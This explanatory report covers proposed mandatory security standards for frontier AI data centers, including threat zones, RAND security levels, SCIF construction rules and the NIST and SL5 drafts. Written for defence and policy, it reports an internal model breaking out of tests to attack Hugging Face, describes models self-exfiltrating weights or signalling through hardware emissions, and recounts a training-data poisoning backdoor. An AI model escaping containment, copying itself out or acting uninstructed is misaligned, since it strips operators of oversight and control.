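# Mandatory Security Standards for AI Data Centers

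## What an AI training facility holds and who might attack it

An AI data center is a building or campus full of chips made for AI, where companies train models and run them for users. A mandatory security standard would set minimum legal protections for any such site that handles frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Proposals usually draw on five measures. Staff guard the site and check one another's work. Hardware tripwires are sensors and circuits that react to tampering by raising an alarm, leaving evidence or erasing secrets. A bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave the protected network in a given time. A kill switch lets the people in charge slow, isolate or stop a model or the whole facility. Facility red teaming means having skilled attackers break in, with permission, and report how they did it.

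As of December 2026, no government requires all five measures, though there are drafts, bills, voluntary standards and some partial requirements. How much the measures could achieve depends on what the facility holds and who might attack it.

### The four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides an AI data center's computing environment into four zones, a scheme that NIST, the US standards agency, first drew up for scientific supercomputers. The paper is a draft that NIST released for comment in July.

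The computing zone, where models are trained and run, holds racks of accelerators, the chips built for AI calculation. Data-center GPUs are the best-known kind. Fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a second network joins the racks. The zone also holds the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. During training, the weights sit in fast memory packaged beside each processor. When the finished model answers users, the accelerators have to keep reading the weights from that memory to produce each fragment of text, so the weights stay in working memory as long as the model is in use. Guo and Tomlinson warn that where several customers share the hardware, memory that the operator fails to clear can expose one customer's data to the next.

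The data storage zone holds training data, finished models and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Facilities need many checkpoints because hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks. With a recent checkpoint, the operator loses only the work done since the last save. However, each checkpoint gives the security team another copy of the weights to guard. Copies can also end up outside the storage zone. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) remarked that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops.

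Users and outside systems connect through the access zone. A gateway there receives requests and routes them to servers, and data transfer nodes move large volumes of data in and out. Weights don't need to be stored in this zone, but a thief who copies them over the main network has to move them through it. Some companies also train one model across several sites. Microsoft, for example, links data centers with dedicated fiber. An attacker could try to intercept the traffic between sites, outside any building.

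Administrators run the site from the management zone, which contains the job schedulers, logs and security monitoring. The zone normally holds no weights, but it gives administrators extensive control over the machines that do, largely through baseboard management controllers. These are small processors on each server's motherboard that let an administrator restart the machine or replace its firmware (the low-level software that starts it up) whatever the main operating system is doing. The controllers have their own network, so an attacker who takes over that network gains control over the servers and a second route for taking data out.

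Guo and Tomlinson leave four areas to a separate NIST effort: the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff. Several of the five measures mainly concern those areas.

### Theft

A model's weights are the obvious target for exfiltration, which means moving protected data out of a facility without authorization. Weights are extremely expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND that shaped most later work, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering.

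Using a stolen copy costs very little by comparison. RAND estimated in 2024 that it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), or under $7 per million words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief does not need the training data, the research team or the months of failed experiments. Thiergart pointed out that the thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

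Model weights are defensible because they are so large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives as an example of current open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes at one byte, a format now common in AI chips. Nobody can memorize that much data or read it out over the telephone, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls weights uniquely defensible for that reason. RAND added that most people who work with a model need to use it but don't need to read the raw numbers, so a developer can give them access through an interface that makes copying hard. Still, a drive that holds 5.6 terabytes fits in a coat pocket, so size helps far more against a thief on the network than against one with physical access to the rack.

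The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing incidents at Meta and Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

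### Sabotage

An attacker may prefer to sabotage a model or the equipment used to train it. Crude attacks target power or cooling, while subtler ones alter the model during training. IAPS's *AI Integrity* describes a 2025 case in which a lone researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, planted malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used as training data. The resulting model, R1, had a hidden way around its own safety guardrails. No security measure at a facility would have stopped this, because the attacker acted only through the public repositories.

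Attackers can also target hardware. Guo and Tomlinson cite research showing that flipping bits in a GPU's memory can badly degrade a model's accuracy. They describe silent data corruption too, in which a defective chip returns wrong answers without reporting an error. Because this happens without an attacker, small errors that a saboteur introduces into a training run can look like ordinary hardware faults.

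Thiergart argued that sabotage will matter more as AI systems take over AI research. Automated research compounds, she reasoned, so a laboratory that loses time at the wrong moment may never catch up, and an evenly matched rival has every reason to cause the delay. If she is right, security will still matter after a rival has equally good models and nothing left to steal. The argument depends on recovery being too slow, and Thiergart conceded that nobody knows whether it would take days, weeks or months.

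### An AI system outside its operators' control

The remaining harm would come from a model inside the facility, which might take unauthorized actions there or send its own weights to computers elsewhere. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, an internal OpenAI model broke out of its tests in 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to.

Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents among a data center's insiders, alongside employees and contractors. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) do the same in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force. They say that defenses against hostile states overlap substantially with defenses against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend), and their first version includes no measures specific to misaligned models.

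The overlap exists when a model tries to copy itself out, since it has to move the same terabytes through the same exits as a thief would. It mostly disappears when the model stays where it is, because a model already running on the accelerators with working credentials doesn't need to move anything out. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from about June 2026, adds that the models kept inside companies are often the riskiest ones. They include versions without safeguards, versions that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the result, and versions with access to the training systems. Thiergart thought that containment could buy time, but that no design would hold a vastly superhuman system indefinitely.

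### Attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the terms the field uses to describe an attacker's strength. It defines five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The definitions below follow the version reprinted in RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

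| Category | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | State agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
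| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The OC3 row covers two quite different attackers, one with a budget of about a million dollars and the other a disgruntled researcher who has far less money but already has a badge and a password. RAND grouped them because defending against each costs about the same.

Each attacker category has a matching security level. For example, a system at SL3 can likely thwart OC3 attackers. The definition of SL5 is more cautious, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. The SL5 Task Force's 2026 draft assumes the same adversary, a group of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure and access that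 a state has built up over decades.

To set the security levels, RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. The experts helped score how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers then generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level where the attack it counters scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for every category up to OC3 and higher only for states, so a company used to fending off criminals may never have considered them.

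RAND's requirements rise sharply with each security level (SL). At SL2, model weights are stored only on servers. At SL3, authorized users reach them through a restricted software interface, and at SL4, hardware limits the rate at which data can leave. At SL5, weights outside production use are kept on a completely isolated network, and everyone who enters is supervised. RAND also called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

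The scale has two limits as a basis for law. It measures protection against theft but not against sabotage, which the SL5 Task Force added to its own aims. The feasibility scores also describe only one operation at a time. If a defense stops 95 percent of serious attempts, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though that total is spread across all their targets.

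The experts agreed less about the higher security levels. Most accepted the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, a legal duty to reach SL5 would delay attackers and raise their costs but provide little certainty of protection.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

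Public estimates of the laboratories' actual security levels come from informed outsiders. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with some SL4-type measures, including a rule that machines run only approved programs and controls on outbound bandwidth, although the bandwidth controls work at the network level and SL4 calls for hardware controls.

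Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to cover criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It does not cover a state that builds a new attack specifically for this target. Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

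These two personal judgments suggest an upward trend of perhaps one level in a year, though they are weak evidence for one. Recent lapses are a reason for caution even about SL3. In April 2026, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, and in the weeks before that the company had accidentally exposed source code for one of its products. Neither incident involved stolen weights, but both were ordinary failures that lower levels are supposed to prevent.

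IAPS believes data centers now under construction are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers, and it gives an economic reason. A company whose model leaks suffers only part of the damage, and the rest falls on national security and other firms, so the company will tend to spend too little on protection. This is the basic case for a mandatory standard, and it holds whatever security level the laboratories have reached today.

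### Research ideas

A guarded building does much less to protect research ideas, which include the training methods, design tricks and know-how that make one laboratory's models better than another's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "algorithmic insights". They consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025, and published their report in July 2026. They kept RAND's nine categories of attack and identified 44 attack vectors. Six are new and specific to ideas: surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of people in conversation, former employees, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak information. Most of these exploit the fact that a person can pass on an idea by telling someone.

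The methods used to build AI models are a valuable target. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance roughly every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. Some of the most valuable methods are also among the shortest to explain, and participants in the study said that a major one could leak at a party. Methods are harder to contain than weights, which can stay on servers as SL2 requires, because methods also appear in code, documents and chat messages, and researchers remember them. The main defense is compartmentalization, which limits each person's knowledge to the part they need. At the highest level, it comes with travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, which few researchers would accept. A rule about data centers also would not cover the offices where most researchers work.

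Guarding weights is still worthwhile. Only someone who already has the chips, data and engineers can use a stolen training recipe, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately, even by a buyer who could never have trained the model. A facility baseline helps most against attackers who cannot build a frontier model themselves. Against a well-equipped rival state, it protects the current model but leaves exposed much of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

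The table matches the five measures to the three harms that a facility can do something about.

| Measure | Theft of weights | Sabotage | AI outside its operators' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site staff | Stop people reaching racks alone or carrying drives out | Guard equipment, power and cooling | Can disconnect machines by hand |
| Hardware tripwires | Detect opened equipment; can erase keys | Reveal tampering with equipment | Little effect |
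| Bandwidth limit | Slows copying over the network | Little effect | Slows self-copying; no effect on a model that stays inside |
| Kill switch | Cuts off a copy in progress, if someone notices | Limits damage, but a saboteur could trigger it | Main purpose |
| Facility red teaming | Finds gaps before a thief does | Finds gaps before a saboteur does | Tests whether containment and shutdown work |

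## What existing security standards require and what they leave out

A company that builds a frontier data center in the United States can choose among many security standards, but few are mandatory unless it works for the government. The federal government also has not designated data centers as critical infrastructure. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) notes that, as a result, no federal agency is responsible for analyzing new threats to them or for leading the national response to an attack.

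Existing security standards were written for government offices, commercial clouds, and rooms for reading intelligence reports. Proposals for AI facilities borrow heavily from these older standards.

### The standards in use today

Most US government security rules for computers trace back to NIST SP 800-53, a large catalog of security measures called controls. The catalog leaves many details to each organization. One optional control requires an entry vestibule, a space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from slipping in behind another, but the organization decides which entrances need one. Another requires tests of whether data can leak out, at whatever interval the organization chooses. An overlay is a document that fills in such details and adds guidance for a particular kind of system. Much depends on the overlay, because two organizations can both follow SP 800-53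 and end up with very different defenses.

| Standard | Who must follow it | Who checks | Demands on buildings | Demands on networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Federal agencies, and contractors whose contracts require it | An agency official, using an assessor's findings | Entry control, visitor records, emergency power; stricter items optional | Guarded connections to the outside, rules on where data may flow |
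| FedRAMP High | Cloud companies that hold highly sensitive unclassified data for federal agencies | Independent assessors, then a federal official | As in SP 800-53, with more blanks filled in | The same, plus government-validated encryption |
| Impact Level 6 | Cloud companies that hold secret data for the Defense Department | The Defense Information Systems Agency | Space approved for classified work, staff with clearances | Separation from unclassified networks |
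| ISO 27001 | Companies that choose it, often because customers insist | A private certification body | Secure perimeter and controlled entry, as strong as the company's risk assessment calls for | Protected and separated networks, on the same basis |
| SOC 2 | Companies that choose it, often because customers insist | An accounting firm | Restricted physical access | Controls on logins and outside connections |
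| ICD 705 | US intelligence agencies, and contractors that hold their most restricted material | A government accrediting official | Continuous enclosure, alarms, soundproofing, shielding | Protected cables, separation of classified and unclassified lines |

Private companies must follow SP 800-53 mainly when they sell to the federal government. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, require contractors to implement it. A laboratory that sells nothing to the government can ignore it. NIST's standards also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve.

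According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, Impact Level 6 starts with FedRAMP High, then adds the federal instruction for national security systems (CNSSI 1253), an overlay for classified information, and the Defense Department's own additions to FedRAMP. Where two layers conflict, the later one takes precedence. This layering makes Impact Level 6 the strictest of the cloud standards, and the SL5 Task Force plans to build its full standard on it.

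ISO 27001 and SOC 2 are the security standards that commercial customers usually ask for. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a working process for finding and treating its risks. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on controls that the company designed for itself. Neither requires a company to defend against attackers of any particular strength, so a company that plans only for criminals can pass both while doing nothing about the eight attacks that RAND judged feasible only for states.

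Europe has something closer to a specification for AI hardware. In June 2026, the standards body ETSI published security requirements for AI computing platforms. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the requirements ban remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts, provide for isolation between customers who share accelerators, and include recovery of training after an attack. They cover the computing platform, so they offer little to someone designing the building around it.

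### How to build a SCIF

ICD 705 goes much further on building security than the other standards. The US Director of National Intelligence issued it in 2010 to govern SCIFs, the rooms and buildings where people handle highly classified intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues base the physical security part of the SL5 Standard on it and summarize its construction rules.

Fences, building entrances and controlled corridors surround the protected room in layers, which raises the chance of noticing an intruder early. The room's walls, floor and ceiling must form one barrier without gaps, and every duct, pipe and power line that passes through must preserve that barrier. The rules prohibit windows unless a safety code requires them, and any required window must be shielded and unable to open. Soundproofing keeps people outside from understanding conversations inside. Sensors cover the entry points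 and detect movement in the room, and guards must respond to an alarm within a fixed number of minutes.

Designers separate red zones, which may hold protected information, from black zones, which have no network path to it. Both can be in the same building. The SL5 draft requires any system with network access to protected models or secrets to be in a red zone, even if that system is in an office far from the data center. Cables carrying data from a weight enclave out of a red zone must run through a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms. The draft requires this even for encrypted traffic, while ordinary SCIF rules require it only for unencrypted traffic.

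The most unusual requirements address information leaking from electronics, a problem known by the code name TEMPEST. As a machine calculates, the changing current in its chips and cables gives off a faint electromagnetic signal, and its power draw varies too. Someone with a sensitive receiver nearby, or a tap on the power line, can sometimes reconstruct part of what the machine is processing. Shielding blocks the electromagnetic signal, dedicated power conditioning hides the changes in power draw, and a ban on wireless devices removes an easy source of leaks.

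An attacker would have trouble collecting terabytes of weights this way. Encryption keys are a much better target, because a key can be as short as 256 bits and may unlock a whole stored checkpoint. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and adds that outside researchers struggle to study it because the chip designs are secret. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

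The draft therefore calls for shielded racks, in addition to the shielded building, for the systems that hold the most sensitive models. The specification it cites requires 100 decibels of attenuation between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which means cutting the signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The draft leaves open whether AI racks need the full 100 decibels.

A room becomes a SCIF only when a government official inspects and accredits it, and once one intelligence agency has done so, the others must accept the result, as the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) describes. Agencies can also withdraw accreditation, in which case they formally notify the Director of National Intelligence through a central register under ODNI's *ICS 705-2*. To get accredited, a private company needs a government sponsor, usually through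 a contract, who can show that the company needs access to classified information, as the vendor guide Adamo Security's *An overview of what's required for the construction of a SCIF* explains. Protecting model weights that a company developed for commercial use does not normally meet that condition.

The rules for SCIFs are also changing. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence told all U.S. SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warned that many existing SCIFs, and perhaps most, would need a complete rebuild because shielding has to be part of the walls, ceilings and doors. A memo of May 4, 2026 then withdrew the planning mechanism that contractors had tied to the 2028 date. The real-estate firm Cushman & Wakefield reports that version 1.5.1 of the technical specifications still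 applies, but that a revision is coming and already accredited facilities will not be exempt from it. An AI standard written this year that required facilities to follow ICD 705 would therefore rely on requirements that are about to change.

### Where the older standards break down

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared the most widely used standards with the architecture of an AI training cluster. It covered SP 800-53, ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It considered only sites dedicated to training frontier models, with one owner and one user.

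Conventional standards are written for threats that cross the network boundary, so they require firewalls and inspection there and between internal segments. But in a training cluster, the vast majority of traffic runs between accelerators. To be fast enough, these networks let one machine read and write another's memory directly. They have no convenient point where a security device could stop and examine the data, which leaves nowhere practical to apply a rule requiring inspection of internal traffic.

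Volume is also a problem for monitoring, because tools that work on an office network may not keep up. Responding to an alarm can be more disruptive than on an office network, where the security team can disconnect a suspicious laptop with little harm if the alarm is false. Cutting off part of a cluster may halt a training run and leave very expensive machines idle. Staff therefore have a strong reason to wait until they are sure, which gives an attacker more time.

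The foundation's survey emphasizes the separate network that connects the baseboard management controllers, because an intruder there may be able to spread across the whole cluster. The foundation wants operators to classify this network as Tier 0, the category for systems whose compromise would give an attacker control of everything else, and to isolate it accordingly.

Firmware creates a related weakness, because the operator has to trust the firmware on every accelerator, network card and switch. Only a few companies make the key components, so even a rich buyer has limited power to demand better security. Guo and Tomlinson explain that malicious firmware runs beneath the operating system, where many security tools cannot detect it, and that some kinds survive both reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk.

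Existing standards do not sufficiently cover access to checkpoint systems or the integrity of the checkpoints they store. A thief can use a stolen checkpoint, and a saboteur can corrupt one to spoil the training run that resumes from it. Checkpoints have no real counterpart in ordinary business computing, where a backup is valuable mostly to the company that made it. Standards written for commercial data centers also rarely recommend adequate protection against electromagnetic leakage.

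The last gap is that the field has no shared vocabulary for stolen weights, altered checkpoints or a poisoned training run. Without one, companies will struggle to compare incidents, and a regulator would struggle to require reports of them.

These gaps are less damning for SP 800-53 than they may sound. The foundation itself describes many of the old controls as directly applicable, and its main recommendation is to start from SP 800-53's baseline for high-impact systems and write an overlay that shows where accelerator networks need something different. An overlay can fill in what SP 800-53 leaves blank, but it can't create a place to inspect traffic if the hardware has none. Addressing that part of the gap requires new equipment or a design that allows an uninspected interior and concentrates on what can leave it.

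### NIST's draft for AI data centers

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and NIST published SP 800-239, draft guidance by Guo and Tomlinson, on July 27, 2026. The comment period closed on September 25.

Besides the firmware, insider and hardware problems already described, the draft lists attacks made through a model's normal query interface. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Guards and network limits do little to stop this because the attacker doesn't need to steal the weights, so the draft recommends logging requests and responses and checking them for suspicious patterns. Other threats come from software and models that operators download from public sources. In December 2022, for example, attackers slipped a malicious component into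 PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library.

The remedies are mostly established good practice. Under "zero trust", each user, machine and program has to prove its identity and permissions repeatedly, even inside the network. A hardware root of trust, a component that an attacker cannot alter, checks software before it runs. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so even the data center's operator cannot read it. Under the draft, a human would also give final approval to critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.

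These are sensible suggestions, but nobody could audit a site against them because the draft contains no numbered requirements, thresholds or tests. Guo and Tomlinson present it as a threat analysis that will lay the groundwork for later guidelines, and they conclude that established standards and best practices for AI data centers are lacking.

The draft's scope is also narrow, because NIST leaves the site perimeter, the building and its utilities, the supply chain and the staff to its separate effort. The draft describes insiders and tampered hardware as threats but gives no method for vetting employees or inspecting shipments. It is concrete about only one of the five measures usually proposed for a baseline, noting that high-security sites can limit the rate of data through their gateways.

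By early December 2026, NIST had published neither a final version nor the companion work on the facility. Two related projects address other gaps. NIST is preparing voluntary SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems. In October, NIST joined the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a short guide to incidents during training and testing. It lists ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, checking containment before restarting, and notifying the government.

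That guide also supplies some of the terms that the Foundation for American Innovation found missing. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or safeguards. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so the theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence service still has no agreed term.

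### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed attempt at a standard for the whole facility has come from outside government. The SL5 Task Force formed in March 2025 and published version 0.1 of its SL5 Standard a year later. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data center companies. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that being listed does not mean endorsement.

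The task force wants laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and the organization of a workforce. A company that builds in 2026 without planning for enclosure cannot add it in six months. Later versions are to add rules that a company could adopt quickly.

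The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. It takes 43 controls from ten of the catalog's families, reprints the NIST text, fills in some of the blanks that NIST leaves for organizations, and adds guidance. For example, SP 800-53 requires vestibules at locations that the organization chooses, and the SL5 overlay requires them at every entry to and exit from a red zone. The draft puts construction rules derived from ICD 705 in a separate chapter because SP 800-53 has no equivalent.

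The resulting facility has two nested networks. The larger SL5 network is air-gapped and supports research, training and the company's internal use of its models. The weight enclaves sit inside it and hold every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights. Only approved, cryptographically signed programs may run in the enclaves, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively. Experiments, including ones that AI models design, run in confined environments outside the enclaves. A hardware cap limits what can leave an enclave, and the accelerators must resist tampering.

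The air gap prevents the public from using models on this network. The draft justifies this by predicting that, as AI automates AI research, the value of a laboratory's best models will come from their use inside the company. That may be right, but a company that wants to sell access to its best model would have to run a copy elsewhere under weaker protection. Anyone who stole that copy would have the same model, however well the air-gapped one was protected.

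Some of the draft's open questions could make parts of it unworkable. One is whether two sites can ever have a safe long-distance connection. The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers in series on each link, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic, but it leaves open whether even this would hold against a leading state. It also confines each enclave to one facility, forbids direct network connections between enclaves, and requires transfers above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Training one model across several campuses may then be impossible, or may require something like daily deliveries of drives. Large developers already train across sites, so this rule would burden them heavily.

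The draft also requires every incoming file to be held in an isolated staging area while software scans it for poisoned training examples and other hidden attacks. People must review whatever the software flags. The draft states that the best current detectors are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, but it requires their use along with research into better ones.

The task force also doubts that private background checks are enough to catch a foreign agent, and it does not know whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. Nvidia's Blackwell generation still relied on the server's main processor for part of its protection, and the companies that sell such chips exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Chip designers settle security features years before a product ships, so buyers who ask late have to choose from existing products.

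A legislature could not simply copy the draft into law, either. The company itself decides which models are capable enough to need SL5 and settles many of the details the draft leaves open. Its own chief security officer or site security manager takes the place of the government official who would accredit a SCIF. These choices make sense in a voluntary standard meant to attract laboratories, but in a mandatory one they would let the regulated company set the scope of its duties and judge its own compliance.

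### SCIF rules on a gigawatt campus

SCIF rules assume a place where people read, talk and type. Some are harder than others to apply to a gigawatt campus, and shielding is not the hardest. A large hall has less surface to shield for each square meter of floor than a small room does. A room 5 meters square and 3 meters high has 110 square meters of wall, floor and ceiling, or 4.4 per square meter of floor, while a hall 100 meters square and 10 meters high has 2.4. Shielding a large hall is a big job, but it costs less per machine than shielding many small rooms.

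The openings in the walls are harder to shield than the walls themselves. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove. If the coolant is water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius, a gigawatt data center needs about 24 tonnes of it every second. The water pipes and power lines have to cross the enclosure without letting signals escape. Engineers know how to shield and filter such crossings, but doing it at this size and on an already rushed construction schedule is difficult.

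The usual way to save money on a SCIF is to make it small, but that mostly doesn't work for an AI data center. An intelligence agency can keep its secrets in one room and run the rest of the building normally, while a training run spreads the weights across the memory of a great many accelerators. Every machine in the run belongs inside the weight enclave, so the enclave covers nearly the whole data center. Offices, systems for lower-risk models and confined experiments can stay outside it.

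People also create security problems, even though few work in a server hall. Hardware at this scale breaks daily, and each repair may bring a technician, a replacement part and perhaps a vendor's specialist into the protected space. A SCIF full of analysts has far less equipment moving in and out.

Some of ICD 705's rules may be unnecessary. Soundproofing protects conversations, so it is valuable in offices where researchers discuss training methods but adds little in halls that hold only machines. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the right subset of ICD 705 depends on whether the aim is to protect only weights and keys or also to prevent sabotage, contain AI systems and protect research ideas. They suspect that SL5 will need an updated ICD 705 and additional rules for AI data centers. The case for additional rules is clearest for sabotage, because ICD 705 is designed to protect secrets.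 A site could comply fully with its transformers and cooling plant behind an ordinary fence.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) provides the best evidence that an SL5 site can be built. Two years after RAND judged SL5 impossible, the paper concludes that proven technology is enough for a data center that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. It also requires limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. Fixed software would be especially difficult for a training campus, where researchers change the code constantly.

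A full SCIF regime for every frontier campus therefore looks unrealistic in the near term. But new buildings could realistically include a continuous enclosure, separate zones, protected cables and filtered power. IAPS notes that such features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, which is a reason to settle the building rules before the rest of a standard is ready. Accreditation may be the bigger constraint, because the government inspects SCIFs one at a time and only for sponsored contractors. The SL5 draft lists as an open question whether a company's own sign-off would provide any meaningful assurance instead of accreditation.

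## On-site staff

"On-site staff" can mean people in three jobs at an AI data center. Guards keep intruders out and answer alarms. Operators run and repair the machines. Resident inspectors work for the government and check that the company follows the rules. Each job needs its own requirements, because a company could comply with a law that only called for staff on site by hiring someone who does none of these jobs, such as a receptionist.

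The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that no US federal rule currently requires clearances or even background checks for people with access to AI data centers. A laboratory training its own model in its own building can decide whom it lets in.

### Guards and alarm times

An alarm is useful only if guards arrive before the thief finishes, so their response time must be shorter than the delay that doors and locks add after the first sensor goes off. Suppose an intruder trips a sensor, then needs three minutes to break through an inner door, one minute to pull a drive and two minutes to get out. The intruder will be gone in six minutes, so guards who take five will meet the intruder on the way out, but guards who take ten will arrive after the drive has been stolen.

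The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues repeats two limits on guard response time from the rules for SCIFs. Guards must respond within 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock the sensitive material in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty, and within 5 minutes for open storage, where the material stays accessible outside containers. The draft does not specify which limit applies to a server hall, but 5 minutes is the natural reading because staff cannot lock a running cluster in a container.

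A five-minute response is hard to achieve on a large campus. A vehicle averaging 30 kilometers an hour covers 2.5 kilometers in that time. If guards spend two minutes receiving the alarm, reaching the vehicle and passing through the entrance, their range drops to 1.5 kilometers, so a big site may need several guard stations. Police from the nearest town would rarely arrive in time, especially since many new campuses are remote.

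Guards are most useful against attackers who have to get close to the site. *Securing the Stack* reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other exposed equipment. Patrols might prevent such attacks, but they could not have stopped the Iranian drones that struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

Some attacks may also be too cheap and quick for guards to matter much. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a visit to an AI data center with former special forces operators, who identified a way to disable the $2 billion facility for $20,000 to $30,000. The site's security lead guessed that repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris withheld the method, but one of the operators said that simple add-ons would block its cheapest versions. Money is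 better spent on a physical barrier against that kind of attack than on another guard.

### Operators and the rules for entry

If administrators can restart servers or replace firmware from home over the management network, an attacker could use the same connection. Closing it means administrators have to work on site. Hardware also fails daily, so someone has to be there to replace parts.

The SL5 draft allows administrators to work from offices in other cities over encrypted links, provided that those offices are also hardened red zones. This is a compromise, because fully local administration would avoid the long-distance connection.

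Under the draft, every position in the company gets one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians who handle model weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances, and the company checks it against private sources it can lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the person and their references.

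Staff obligations grow with each level. People at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 face further restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The company repeats its screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and monitors people more closely at higher levels.

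Only SenL-5 holders may enter a red zone unescorted. Two authorized people must be present at all times so that no one is alone with a protected asset, a rule called two-person integrity. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors' repair technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company must log what they do.

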